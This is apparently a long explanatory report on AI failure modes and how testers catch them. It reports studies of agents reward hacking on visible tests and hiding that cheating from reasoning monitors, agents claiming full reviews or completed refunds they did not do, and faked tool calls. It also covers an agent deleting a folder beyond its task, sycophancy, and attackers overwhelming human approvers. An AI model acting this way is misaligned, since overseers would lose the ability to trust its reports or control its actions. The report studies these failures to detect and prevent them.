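- State the criterion plainly ("only hospital payroll counts") and leave the program as it is. An assistant that had misread the request should now drop Daniel, while one that was pursuing the program's approval may keep him.
- Leave the request as it is, but tell the assistant that the manager will read the list herself and that no program will check it. An assistant that had misread the request should still list Daniel, while one that was pursuing approval has lost its reason to.

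In Vaid's study, as in the first experiment, every agent's instructions stated the rule. Many agents cheated anyway, so they can't simply have lacked the information. Changing what agents knew about the check also changed their behaviour. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when told that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents with an empty record who weren't told this.

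Even so, some of this behaviour may have been misreading. An agent could take the wrong expected answer as a sign of what the user wanted, or the label "accepted" as permission to ignore the rule. When Vaid added a note admitting that the test was faulty, cheating fell from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in GPT-5.6 Terra, but only from 95% to 81% in GPT-5.6 Luna. Some agents may therefore have misread what the user wanted, but misreading is a less likely explanation for those that still cheated after reading the note.

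In their written reasoning, agents that cheated often cited the accepted work as their justification, but Vaid warns that such reasoning can leave out the real causes. Vaid also measured an internal signal associated with permission to cheat in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On the scale used, 0 was the level for an agent working alone and 1 was the level after the model was told that cheating was allowed. The signal was 0.49 when the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without labels. This fits the idea that agents treat acceptance as permission, but the margins of error overlap, and the signal may work differently in larger models.

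### How far the remedies carry over

The most direct way to remove a shortcut is to train the model on cases where the shortcut fails. If the template misleads in half of the training applications, relying on it gives only 50% accuracy, and the model has to learn something else to do better. But this removes only the shortcut that the hospital knows about. If most of the agency's applicants also lived in the same town, the model could learn to use their addresses instead.

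Judging by the second Epic model, training on local data helps with new populations, but a hospital can't assume another hospital's results will apply to it. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. Repeating the test would also make sense when the patients or the hospital's routines change, since the model can then become less accurate.

Developers can also limit where a system operates, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways. This works immediately, even if nobody knows the cause of the problem, but it makes the system less useful. The system must also detect when it has reached the limit. The AI in a hands-off driving feature can get this wrong, so Abbaspour and colleagues recommend confirming its result with different kinds of sensors.

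To counter reward hacking, Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. The study did not try this, but it found that the share of agents that cheated by copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Punishing cheating in training can backfire. In a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which Vaid cites, a program checked agents' reasoning for signs of cheating and lowered their reward when it found any. Under strong training, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

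A model's good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another either. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule throughout Vaid's experiments, but Hu and colleagues found in a 2026 study that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The newer Claude model may be better trained, or the two studies may have tested different weaknesses. Finding out would require running both Claude models on both sets of tasks.

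## Silent malfunction: wrong results without an error signal

In one version of the hospital's wrong shortlist, the file reader got no text from Farida's scanned application, but the assistant still reported that it had reviewed all sixty. The failure was silent because nothing prompted the manager to open the folder. Flattery, biased rankings, misread requests and invented facts about the world can be just as silent. Such errors can last a long time because nobody looks for a cause until somebody notices the result is wrong.

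### Why nothing looks wrong

Ordinary programs often fail by crashing or printing an error message. A language model writes equally fluent text whether it is right or wrong, and the code it writes can run without being correct. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat gave an agent astrophysics problems. When it had to solve them in one go, its main failure was valid code that produced plausible but inaccurate results.

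A tool can also do exactly what the agent told it to and still not do what the user needed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations between software developers and agents. In one, a developer wanted changes added to a pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code into a project. The agent prepared the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the work and reported "Done". Every command had succeeded, but the agent had uploaded the work to a different copy of the project, so the pull request stayed as it was.

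Users often can't see any of this, because many people read only the agent's report on its own work. Another agent in the same study ran a program that checks code for errors but kept only one line of the output, which showed that the program had checked 236 files and changed none. The agent reported "All clean", although that line didn't rule out errors, and a later check found one.

### The silent-failure rate

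To measure silent failures, testers have to separate them from crashes and from honest admissions of failure. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, do this with three conditions:

silent-failure rate = attempts with a valid output, a claim of completion and at least one failed check / all attempts

In one experiment, agents had to design simple mechanical parts, such as a plate with four holes, by writing code. A program then measured each part and compared it with the written description, using 122 checks across 13 tasks. Four models from three companies each tried every task three times, which gave 156 attempts for each way of working.

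In the first way of working, the model wrote the code once and got no feedback. In the second, it received measurements of its part and could revise the code, and the software let it finish only after it had seen measurements of the final version. The measurements didn't include the required values, so the model still had to compare them with the description. In the third, the same model acted as planner, coder and checker.

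| Result | No feedback | Measure before claiming | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed to be done, part correct | 98 | 121 | 85 |
| Claimed to be done, valid part with an error (silent failure) | 22 (14.1%) | 5 (3.2%) | 4 (2.6%) |
| Claimed to be done, no valid part | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Did not claim to be done | 3 | 30 | 67 |

The 33 false claims in the third row don't count as silent, because the code failed to produce a part and anyone would notice. An engineer who receives a valid part therefore faces a higher risk than 14.1%. Without feedback, 22 of the 120 valid parts that came with a claim of completion (18.3%) were wrong. When the model had to measure first, 4% were wrong.

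The checker caught about as many errors but approved parts much less readily, withholding approval from 11 correct ones. The extra roles didn't help the model make more correct parts than it made without feedback.

Rodrigues and colleagues also gave models the same measurements but let them claim completion before seeing those for their latest code. This produced 14 silent failures instead of 5. Chance could explain that difference, but the share of claims that were correct also fell from 96% to 68%, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Checking after the last change and before the claim seems to matter.

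Even then, a model can fail to act on the evidence. DeepSeek V3.2 made a bushing, a kind of sleeve, with a hole that stopped halfway through. The measurements showed the flaw, and the model mentioned it in its final reply but still declared the part done.

The rate also depends on how thorough the checks are. When Rodrigues and colleagues regraded the stored parts with stricter checks, they found 17 silent failures that the original checks had missed, including a plate whose holes went only 5 mm into 8 mm of material. But some of the counted failures are doubtful, because 13 of the 31 in the table came from a bracket whose description can be read two ways. Without that task, the rate was 11.1% with no feedback and 1.4% when the model had to measure first. Thirteen simple parts are enough to compare ways of working, but not to show how often agents fail silently at other jobs.

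### Conversations that fail without a complaint

Most conversations with an assistant produce nothing a program can measure, so companies often rely on users to complain or correct the assistant when something goes wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tested how many failures this misses.

Potts and Sudhof analysed 168,563 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. A Claude model labelled each one for signs of trouble and judged that the user's goal had not been met in 29,640 of them, or 18%. The user gave a visible sign that something was wrong in 6,582 of these failures, but not in the other 23,058, or 78%. The researchers sort these silent failures into eight patterns, and one conversation can show several.

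| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| The drift | The assistant pursues a related goal instead of the user's |
| The confidence trap | It gives a wrong answer with complete confidence |
| The silent mismatch | It misunderstands the request, gets a fact wrong or avoids the task without openly refusing |
| The death spiral | It keeps repeating itself |
| The contradiction unravel | It contradicts itself |
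| The walkaway | The user gives up and leaves |
| The partial recovery | It corrects itself or does part of the task, but the user's goal remains unmet |
| The mystery failure | The labels show a failure but nothing about its nature |

The drift and the confidence trap were the most common, and each occurred more often than visible failure. Complaints were relatively frequent in conversations about software, probably because developers can run the code and see that it doesn't work.

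The researchers then had a stronger Claude model examine about 1,000 of the failures, chosen so that every pattern was well represented. In 79% of them, it found what Potts and Sudhof call "generate rather than clarify", in which the assistant answers when it should have asked what the user meant. This fits the experiments in which models recognised ambiguous questions but answered them anyway.

The 78% figure needs qualifying because about 63% of the conversations in the original sample consisted of one request and one answer, so the user wrote no follow-up in which a complaint could appear. Among longer conversations, 54.7% of failures were invisible, which is a fairer estimate.

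A failure also counts as "invisible" if the text contains no sign of a problem, even when the user spotted the error and closed the window. The figure therefore shows what a company would miss if it looked only for complaints, not how often users were fooled.

A model labelled the conversations, and nobody asked the users whether they had got what they wanted. Each of the two researchers checked 100 conversations and found the labels good. The stronger model also confirmed 93% of the failures it examined, but both models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes. GPT-5.2 labelled a smaller sample and found much the same mix of patterns.

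The chats date from April 2023 to May 1, 2024, and came mainly from GPT-4. Potts and Sudhof argue that the patterns will outlast that model, because the stronger Claude model classified 94% of the failures as ones that would persist with a more capable assistant. This evidence is weak because the answer was nearly always "probably", and the model gave a similar answer for 89% of the visible failures, so it may have been biased against predicting improvement. Tests on recent conversations would give better evidence than a forecast.

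### Agents that report work they did not do

An agent's work leaves a record, so testers can compare what it reported with what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built a test called OverclaimBench to do this. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to look for security problems in a billing service or to check a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection was small enough for the model to take in at once, and the researchers had planted defects in the files.

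A file counted as read if the agent received at least one line that appeared nowhere else in the collection. By this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. An AI judge then compared each agent's report with the list of files that agent had read.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
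| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two kinds of report misleading. Misleading reports occurred in 80.4% of the incomplete runs and 54.6% of all runs. Among incomplete runs, the rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6's misleading reports usually did not mention the files it had skipped, while Claude Fable 5's usually stated that it had read every file.

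The last column shows that agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read something from every file. They missed more because of what they hadn't read, not because of the false claim. Agents reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 2% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted the gap missed even more defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete and could look for themselves.

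When the researchers required six of the models to share the reading with other agents, more runs covered every file. But among the runs that still missed files, 83% to 100% of reports were misleading, depending on the model.

These rates come from demanding tasks, and rates in everyday use could be much lower. Smyth and colleagues used large, interconnected collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus.

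The problem appears to be common in real work too. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a developer challenged them, 69% had overstated what the work achieved. Sorting out such a problem took the developer another 4.3 messages on average. All the developers had chosen to publish their conversations, so they may not be typical. Smyth and colleagues' *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 sessions. Inaccurate reports made up about 23% of the episodes in which an agent departed from what its user wanted.

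Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) checks the reports of agents that build other agents against records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

### False success, and judges that miss it

An agent can also claim to have changed something when nothing has changed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success. For example, an airline's AI agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund is on its way when the airline's database has no record of one.

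Advani studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight models. In 1,730 of them, the database did not end in the state the task required. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message and found 616 false successes. They made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks. About 6% of all conversations were false successes.

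The full paper gives 45–48% for airline and retail tasks in some places and 44–52% in others, and its own counts support the narrower range. It also reports 75.8% on AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. The AppWorld figure needs particular care because it comes from older models such as GPT-4o and leaves out agents that stopped without reporting a result. Advani's workshop abstract covers only the customer-service conversations.

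In the telecom tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer could also act on the system and see whether something had worked. This independent check may discourage false claims or expose problems before the conversation ends. But only one set of tasks had it, so something else about telecom could explain the low rate.

Many companies use another language model to judge whether an agent succeeded. Advani tried five such judges with several sets of instructions. Their AUC, the measure used for the sepsis model, was at most 0.65 on the customer-service conversations, not much better than chance. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion, and false successes end with one too.

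A simple statistical program that learned which words and phrases accompany false success did much better, with an AUC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If staff could review a tenth of all conversations, those picked by the program would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the program's alarms would be false. The program also did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, so a company would need examples from its own business.

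The judges in this experiment are now old, and a judge may do better when it checks one claim at a time. Yang and colleagues gave agents' reports, along with the records of their work, to GPT-6 Astra. It caught 60% of the unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them, and 87% when a procedure made it compare each claim with the relevant record. With the procedure, 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Both methods used the same model, so the gain came from the procedure. The two studies set different tasks, so they don't show how much of the improvement over the older judges came from the newer model.

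### How outside checks rescue an agent

A separate check can catch mistakes that an agent misses. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 long runs in which agents repaired software, operated computers through text commands or analysed scientific data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run.

When software-repair agents made a mistake, they overlooked it in their reasoning 76% of the time, yet they solved 72% of their tasks. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. When a software-repair agent breaks something, a test fails or the program prints an error that points to the faulty line, so the agent can repair the damage even if it hadn't suspected a mistake. A computer-use agent may realise that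 a setting is wrong but have no test to check whether its repair worked.

This explanation is plausible, although the two kinds of task differed in other ways. Without an outside signal, one mistake often led to another. A software agent got the next step wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. For computer-use agents, the figures were 5% and 58%. In 84% of the failed runs in these two fields, the last step looked correct on its own, so a person who read only the end would have seen nothing wrong.

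Outside checks protect only what they cover. In one run that counted as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 runs of agent systems on security tasks. Some began as an omission at one stage and carried over into later ones.

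### From one bad character to a false news story

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed such chains through a working system. Wu runs a personal assistant that carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting articles and sending a daily digest. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic monitor showed that all was well. One of them unfolded like this:

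1. Text from a web page contained a malformed character, which interrupted a program while it was writing a request to a language model.
2. The system rejected the incomplete request and returned an error message.
3. A logging function wrote that message to the channel meant for results, so the next program stored it as if it were a finding from the articles.
4. Another language model, which had the job of finding connections between the findings, saw a series of error messages. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", although the company, which hosts AI models, had no such crisis.
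5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as part of a routine digest.

Wu separates the trigger of an incident from its amplifier and its concealer. Here the trigger was the malformed character, the amplifier was the design that let error messages into the results, and the concealer was whatever kept people from noticing. Removing that character would have achieved little, because the web will always contain others. A one-line change that sent error messages to a separate channel broke the whole chain.

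The incidents stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest, the computer's security settings had blocked a backup. The same settings blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, and the tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. In another case, 67 automatic checks had passed for months because each ran an empty piece of code.

People caught about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing that something seemed odd. Wu also reviewed 15 incidents and found that the system's rule-based audits would have fully prevented none of them. After Wu added new rules, the audits would have blocked a repeat of 13 of the 15, or 87%. Checks of this kind are good at catching repeats of known problems but poor at catching new ones.

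The study covers one person's system, and Wu classified the incidents with Claude, without independent reviewers. It includes only failures that escaped the automatic tests and that somebody eventually found. The tests may have stopped many others, and some failures may still be continuing unnoticed.

### Checking the world instead of the report

The most direct remedy is to check the result itself. A company can look in its database for the refund instead of trusting the agent's message, and a developer can open the pull request. At the hospital, a program could count the applications that produced readable text. The count would be fifty-nine, so the manager would know one was missing before she read the shortlist.

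Such a check has to be able to fail. Wu now tests each new alarm by deliberately causing the problem it is meant to detect, and this testing revealed the 67 empty checks. A check must also distinguish between finding nothing and being unable to look. The hospital's file reader did not do this when it passed on an empty page.

Where nobody can check every result, developers can require agents to support their claims. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, such as summarizing an attachment that the agent could not open. They ran six models under three sets of instructions. The first asked only for an accurate and helpful answer. The second also told the model not to claim anything it had not observed and to disclose the problem. The third, called an evidence contract, required a four-part report covering status,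 evidence, limitation and next action.

| | Ordinary instructions | Told to be transparent | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful responses | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The request for transparency helped some models much more than others. It cut Claude Sonnet 5's rate of false success from 34% to 3%, but Nemotron Super 3's only from 26.5% to 20.5%. With the evidence contract, no model's rate exceeded 2%. Having to fill in a line for evidence may make a model less likely to omit that it has none. But the contract changed the wording, rules and layout together, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

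The results apply to a narrow situation. In the first three models tested, false success under ordinary instructions occurred mainly when the user demanded a choice between set answers or asked the model to hide the failure, and it was close to zero when the user applied no pressure. Every task involved a failed tool, so the researchers could not tell whether the contract makes models deny success when a tool has worked. Also, the person scoring an answer could often tell from its layout that the contract had been used.

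More importantly, the models had information showing that the tool had failed. An evidence contract would not have helped Farida if the assistant had no sign that her page was empty. The contract would work better if software filled in the evidence from its own records, for example "text received from 59 of 60 files", so that detecting the gap didn't depend on the assistant.

Developers can also reward accurate reports in training. Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the report separately from the work, so that an agent gains nothing by overstating what it did. They warn against penalising only false claims, since an agent could then avoid the penalty by reporting as little as possible. A good report should state both what the agent achieved and what remains unchecked.

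### Does a false report imply an intention to deceive?

A person who claimed to have read sixty applications after reading fifty-nine might be lying, careless or mistaken. If an AI system makes the same false report, you can't tell from the report alone which of these descriptions, if any, fits. The studies don't require a theory of what the model wanted, because they compare its statement with something outside it. Smyth and colleagues compare the report with the record of files the agent read, Advani uses the database, and Rodrigues and colleagues use the measured part. Zhu and colleagues check whether the model had received the evidence its claim would need.

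Several explanations involve no plan to deceive. In Wu's incident, the model wrote a coherent story about the material it had received, as instructed. Training may also reward work that looks finished. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders who can't see the whole record may prefer a report that claims completeness to one that admits a gap. They cite OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions, but the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. Alternatively, a model may have learned to report completion because it always completed the easier tasks in its training.

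Some behaviour is harder to explain this way. Rahman and colleagues found agents that forged a passing check or simulated a finished run. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

The manager needs to find the missing application whatever the cause, but the cause matters more when she chooses a safeguard. If the assistant merely failed to notice the empty page, a count of readable files would be enough, but if it adjusts its behaviour to whatever the checker looks at, the count has to come from a record it can't alter. Testers could look for such adjustment by telling some assistants that a program will compare their report with the file log, telling others nothing, and checking whether the two groups read and report differently.

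## Why testers need a list of failure modes, and whether it can be complete

A developer can run many tests on a new model and still miss a failure that none of them were designed to find. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days.

### How the GPT-4o update got through

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

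OpenAI had four kinds of evidence before the release:

- Automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of the model's behaviour, generally gave good results.
- In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it.
- Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.
- Staff who chat with every new model before release had doubts. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

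None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include this work. The company had to weigh good test results against a few testers' unease, and it chose to release the model.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

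The A/B test was a weak safeguard because its measures included the same thumbs ratings that training had begun to reward. If users rate agreeable answers higher, a more sycophantic model will score better on those ratings.

### What a missing entry does to a safety argument

The updated model could flatter users without being broken, so the flattery triggered no alert, and someone had to look for it or find it by chance. OpenAI's testers came close to finding it, but they had no test to measure what made them uneasy.

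OpenAI's Model Spec already mentioned sycophancy, but OpenAI's pre-release tests did not cover it. Listing a failure mode therefore helps only if somebody has to test for it and a bad result can stop the release. OpenAI has since promised to meet both conditions for sycophancy.

The same gap can weaken a safety case, which is a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, say that such an argument has to model the risks and state its assumptions. If it goes through the known failure modes one by one, it relies on this inequality:

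chance of a failure ≤ sum of the chances of the listed modes + chance of an unlisted mode

Suppose the hospital lists ten ways its assistant could spoil a shortlist, and tests show that each affects at most 0.1% of shortlists. Together, the listed modes then spoil at most 1%. If unlisted modes spoil another 3%, the total could be as high as 4%, and more testing of the ten listed modes won't reduce the 3%.

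Casper and Mindermann similarly argue, using GPT-4o as their example, that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. They call for quick, exploratory pre-release testing that covers as many risks as possible.

### Lists built from reported incidents

Testers can build a list by collecting failures that have already harmed someone. The AI Incident Database gathers public reports of these failures, but the reports usually describe what a system was for and not why it failed. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, therefore record the system's goal, the methods it used and the technical causes of the failure for each incident. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and can create a new label when none fits.

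Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The system's goal, translation, is obvious from the reports. To find likely causes, annotators look up earlier incidents with the same goal and apply what experts know about such systems. For this incident, the scheme lists biased data and too little training data as causes.

Looking up earlier cases saves time, but it can carry a wrong guess from one incident to the next. Marking a label "potential" at least shows readers where the annotators were guessing. In the first 41 incidents, they marked 51% of labels this way. The AI Incident Database's page for this scheme, *GMF*, now lists generalisation failure as the most common known cause, with 68 incidents. This broadly matches the sepsis model's problems with unfamiliar conditions.

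In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from two public databases. Two researchers practised together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. They found 14 failure modes. The numbers in the table add up to more than 499 because an incident can involve several failure modes.

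| Stage | Failure modes and number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Design | Problematic collection or use of data (86), poor training data (25), resource demands (3) |
| Development and evaluation | Hallucination (56), failure to meet users' expectations (36), weakness against adversarial prompts (19), failed safety guardrails (13), lack of common sense (2) |
| Release | Use that the developer didn't anticipate (6), unclear information about the system's limits (3) |
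| Use | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), disputes over whether someone used AI (7) |

Neither sycophancy nor silent failure has an entry of its own. The databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months rarely appear in them. Someone who receives flattering advice every day may have no specific event to report, and failures that nobody notices go unreported. Li and colleagues also warn of reporting bias. Deepfakes attract attention, while companies have little incentive to publish problems they find in their own tests.

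Lists built from incidents can also be late to include a failure mode. Casper and Mindermann cite a study of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that posts about attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists covered the subject.

### Lists built from records of AI at work

Testers can identify failure modes without waiting for harm if they can read full records of what agents did. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts 1,642 records from systems of several agents into 14 failure modes. These fall under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result.

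A list of this kind is useful only if different people would apply it in the same way. Three annotators independently labelled 15 of MAST's records and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which is high. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance agreement can be large. In one check of the labels for the WildChat conversations, Potts and Sudhof report 93% agreement on whether a conversation showed "the drift", in which the assistant pursues a goal related to the user's, but kappa was only 0.32. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement, because the label was rare in that sample and two annotators who nearly always answer "no" will usually agree. For "the confidence trap", agreement was lower, at 88%, but kappa was higher, at 0.70.

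MAST's creators don't claim that it covers every failure, and later work has found some that don't fit it neatly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three failures with the taxonomy. Two fit well. In one, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view, and in the other, later agents trusted earlier evidence without checking it. In the third, agents that were supposed to reach a consensus settled around a midpoint, and no single MAST entry fitted cleanly.

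The choice of records also limits what a list can include. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds its taxonomy from discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so the taxonomy can miss problems in discussions that ended correctly, such as two errors that cancelled out.

People who use one assistant for months may notice patterns that are absent from short records. Beyer (2026), in *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, describes 22 patterns from more than 660 hours of work with Claude, mainly on legal research. Beyer argues that lists by Microsoft and the American standards agency NIST put six different errors under one heading, hallucination or "confabulation". For example, a model may fill a gap with something plausible, or it may confirm an answer when the user has asked it to check. More source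 material could help with the first error but might not help with the second.

This is weak evidence about how common the patterns are, because it comes from one user working with one model. Beyer also named many of the errors by asking Claude what kind of mistake it had made, yet one of the 22 patterns is that the model invents tidy explanations of its mistakes afterwards. There is better support for another pattern, in which the model gradually stops following rules agreed early in a project. Beyer says that no "snapshot evaluation" would reveal this. The experiment that tracked 20 project decisions through repeated summaries found something similar, so testers can measure at least one form of it with a long enough test.

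### Lists built from expert and hazard analysis

Experts can also try to predict failures. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper* used failure mode and effects analysis, an older engineering method. Analysts list a system's steps or functions, ask how each could go wrong, and identify the causes and effects. Microsoft applied the method to existing agents and to ones it expected people to build.

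Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports how well the first list predicted the failures seen during a year in which the company's testers attacked real agents. Some predictions came true, including the failure that testers exploited most consistently, which was getting past the human who is supposed to approve an agent's actions, for instance by sending so many requests that the person stops reading them. Other predictions were wrong, and nobody had anticipated some of the failures.

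Microsoft added seven entries. One covers attacks on agents through on-screen content, such as text too small for people to read. The first version had no similar entry, because agents that operate a computer through its screen had not yet moved from research into wide use.

All seven additions concern attackers or information that would help them, which is natural for a security team's list. But this means that a year of testing added little about agents that go wrong without an attacker. A hospital that relied only on the seven new entries would not think to test what happens to Farida's scanned application.

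The car standard ISO 21448 takes a different approach, because it makes the unknown part of the problem explicit. ISO divides the scenarios that a system might meet into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. For the hospital's assistant, they could look like this:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A scanned page with no readable text, after the hospital has learned of the problem | A typed application in the usual layout |
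| Unknown | The same scanned page, before anyone has thought of it | An unusual font that the file reader handles correctly |

The standard has separate chapters on evaluating known and unknown scenarios, and each requires an estimate of the remaining risk. Engineers can reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the design, but they have to search for the unknown ones first, for example by driving on many kinds of road.

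It is more honest to include the unknown than to leave it out, but the method is harder to apply to a general assistant. A carmaker can restrict a feature to motorways and then sample motorway driving. People can ask ChatGPT for almost anything, so its developer has no comparable set of conditions to sample from.

### Two senses of "complete"

ISO's four areas cover every possible scenario, because a scenario is either known or unknown and either hazardous or not. But a tester can't work out from them what to try. Dividing errors by when they arise has the same limitation. If a shortlist is wrong, the error arose before the manager made her request, while the assistant carried it out, or when it reported the result. These three periods cover every error, but a tester couldn't write a test from the words "while the assistant carried it out".

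A tester who reads "The file reader gets no text from a scanned page" in a list of failure modes knows to put a scanned page in the folder. But nobody can prove that a list of such specific entries is complete, because someone may always send a file in a format that nobody considered.

These are two different senses of completeness, and confusing them can make a list look better than it is. For example, the last of Potts and Sudhof's eight patterns of silent failure, "the mystery failure", is a catch-all, which gives every unexplained failure a place in the scheme. But it was the third most common pattern, so the seven specific patterns left many failures unexplained.

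The size of such a leftover category also depends on which model does the labelling. When GPT-5.2 labelled a sample of the conversations, mystery failures were much more common than when Claude models did the labelling. Potts and Sudhof think GPT-5.2 simply applied fewer labels. In one version of their instructions, they tell annotators to use the category "sparingly", which would make it smaller without explaining any more failures.

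A stronger Claude model examined 117 mystery failures and attributed 74% mainly to how the model that failed had behaved in the conversation. In 6% of cases, it could not decide whether the cause was that model's behaviour or its abilities. The category therefore seems to reflect gaps in the labels more than unexplainable failures. Mystery failures were especially common in creative writing and lifestyle advice, so those would be good places to look for new entries for the list.

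A broad division is still useful because an empty heading prompts people to look for missing failures. If the hospital's list has twenty entries about carrying out the task and none about reporting the result, somebody should ask why. But a division into parts can hide failures that involve several parts. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed. Six components give testers 15 pairs and 20 groups of three to consider. The GPT-4o update may be an example, since OpenAI believes the problem came from combining changes that had looked good separately.

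### Estimating what the list misses

Although testers can't prove that a list of specific failure modes is complete, they can estimate how often the next failure will be of a new type. Suppose the hospital has logged 200 failures and sorted them by type, and 6 of them are the only one of their type. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from Alan Turing's idea, is

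chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all failures logged = 6/200 = 3%

This works because a failure picked at random from the log can stand in for the next one found. Six of the 200 failures are the only ones of their type, so each would have been new to a log of the other 199.

The mathematics is short. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of all failures, the expected number of types that appear exactly once among N failures is

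Σ N × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1)

Dividing by N gives Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1), the chance that a failure belongs to a type absent from N − 1 other failures. With 200 failures, using 199 instead of 200 hardly changes the result.

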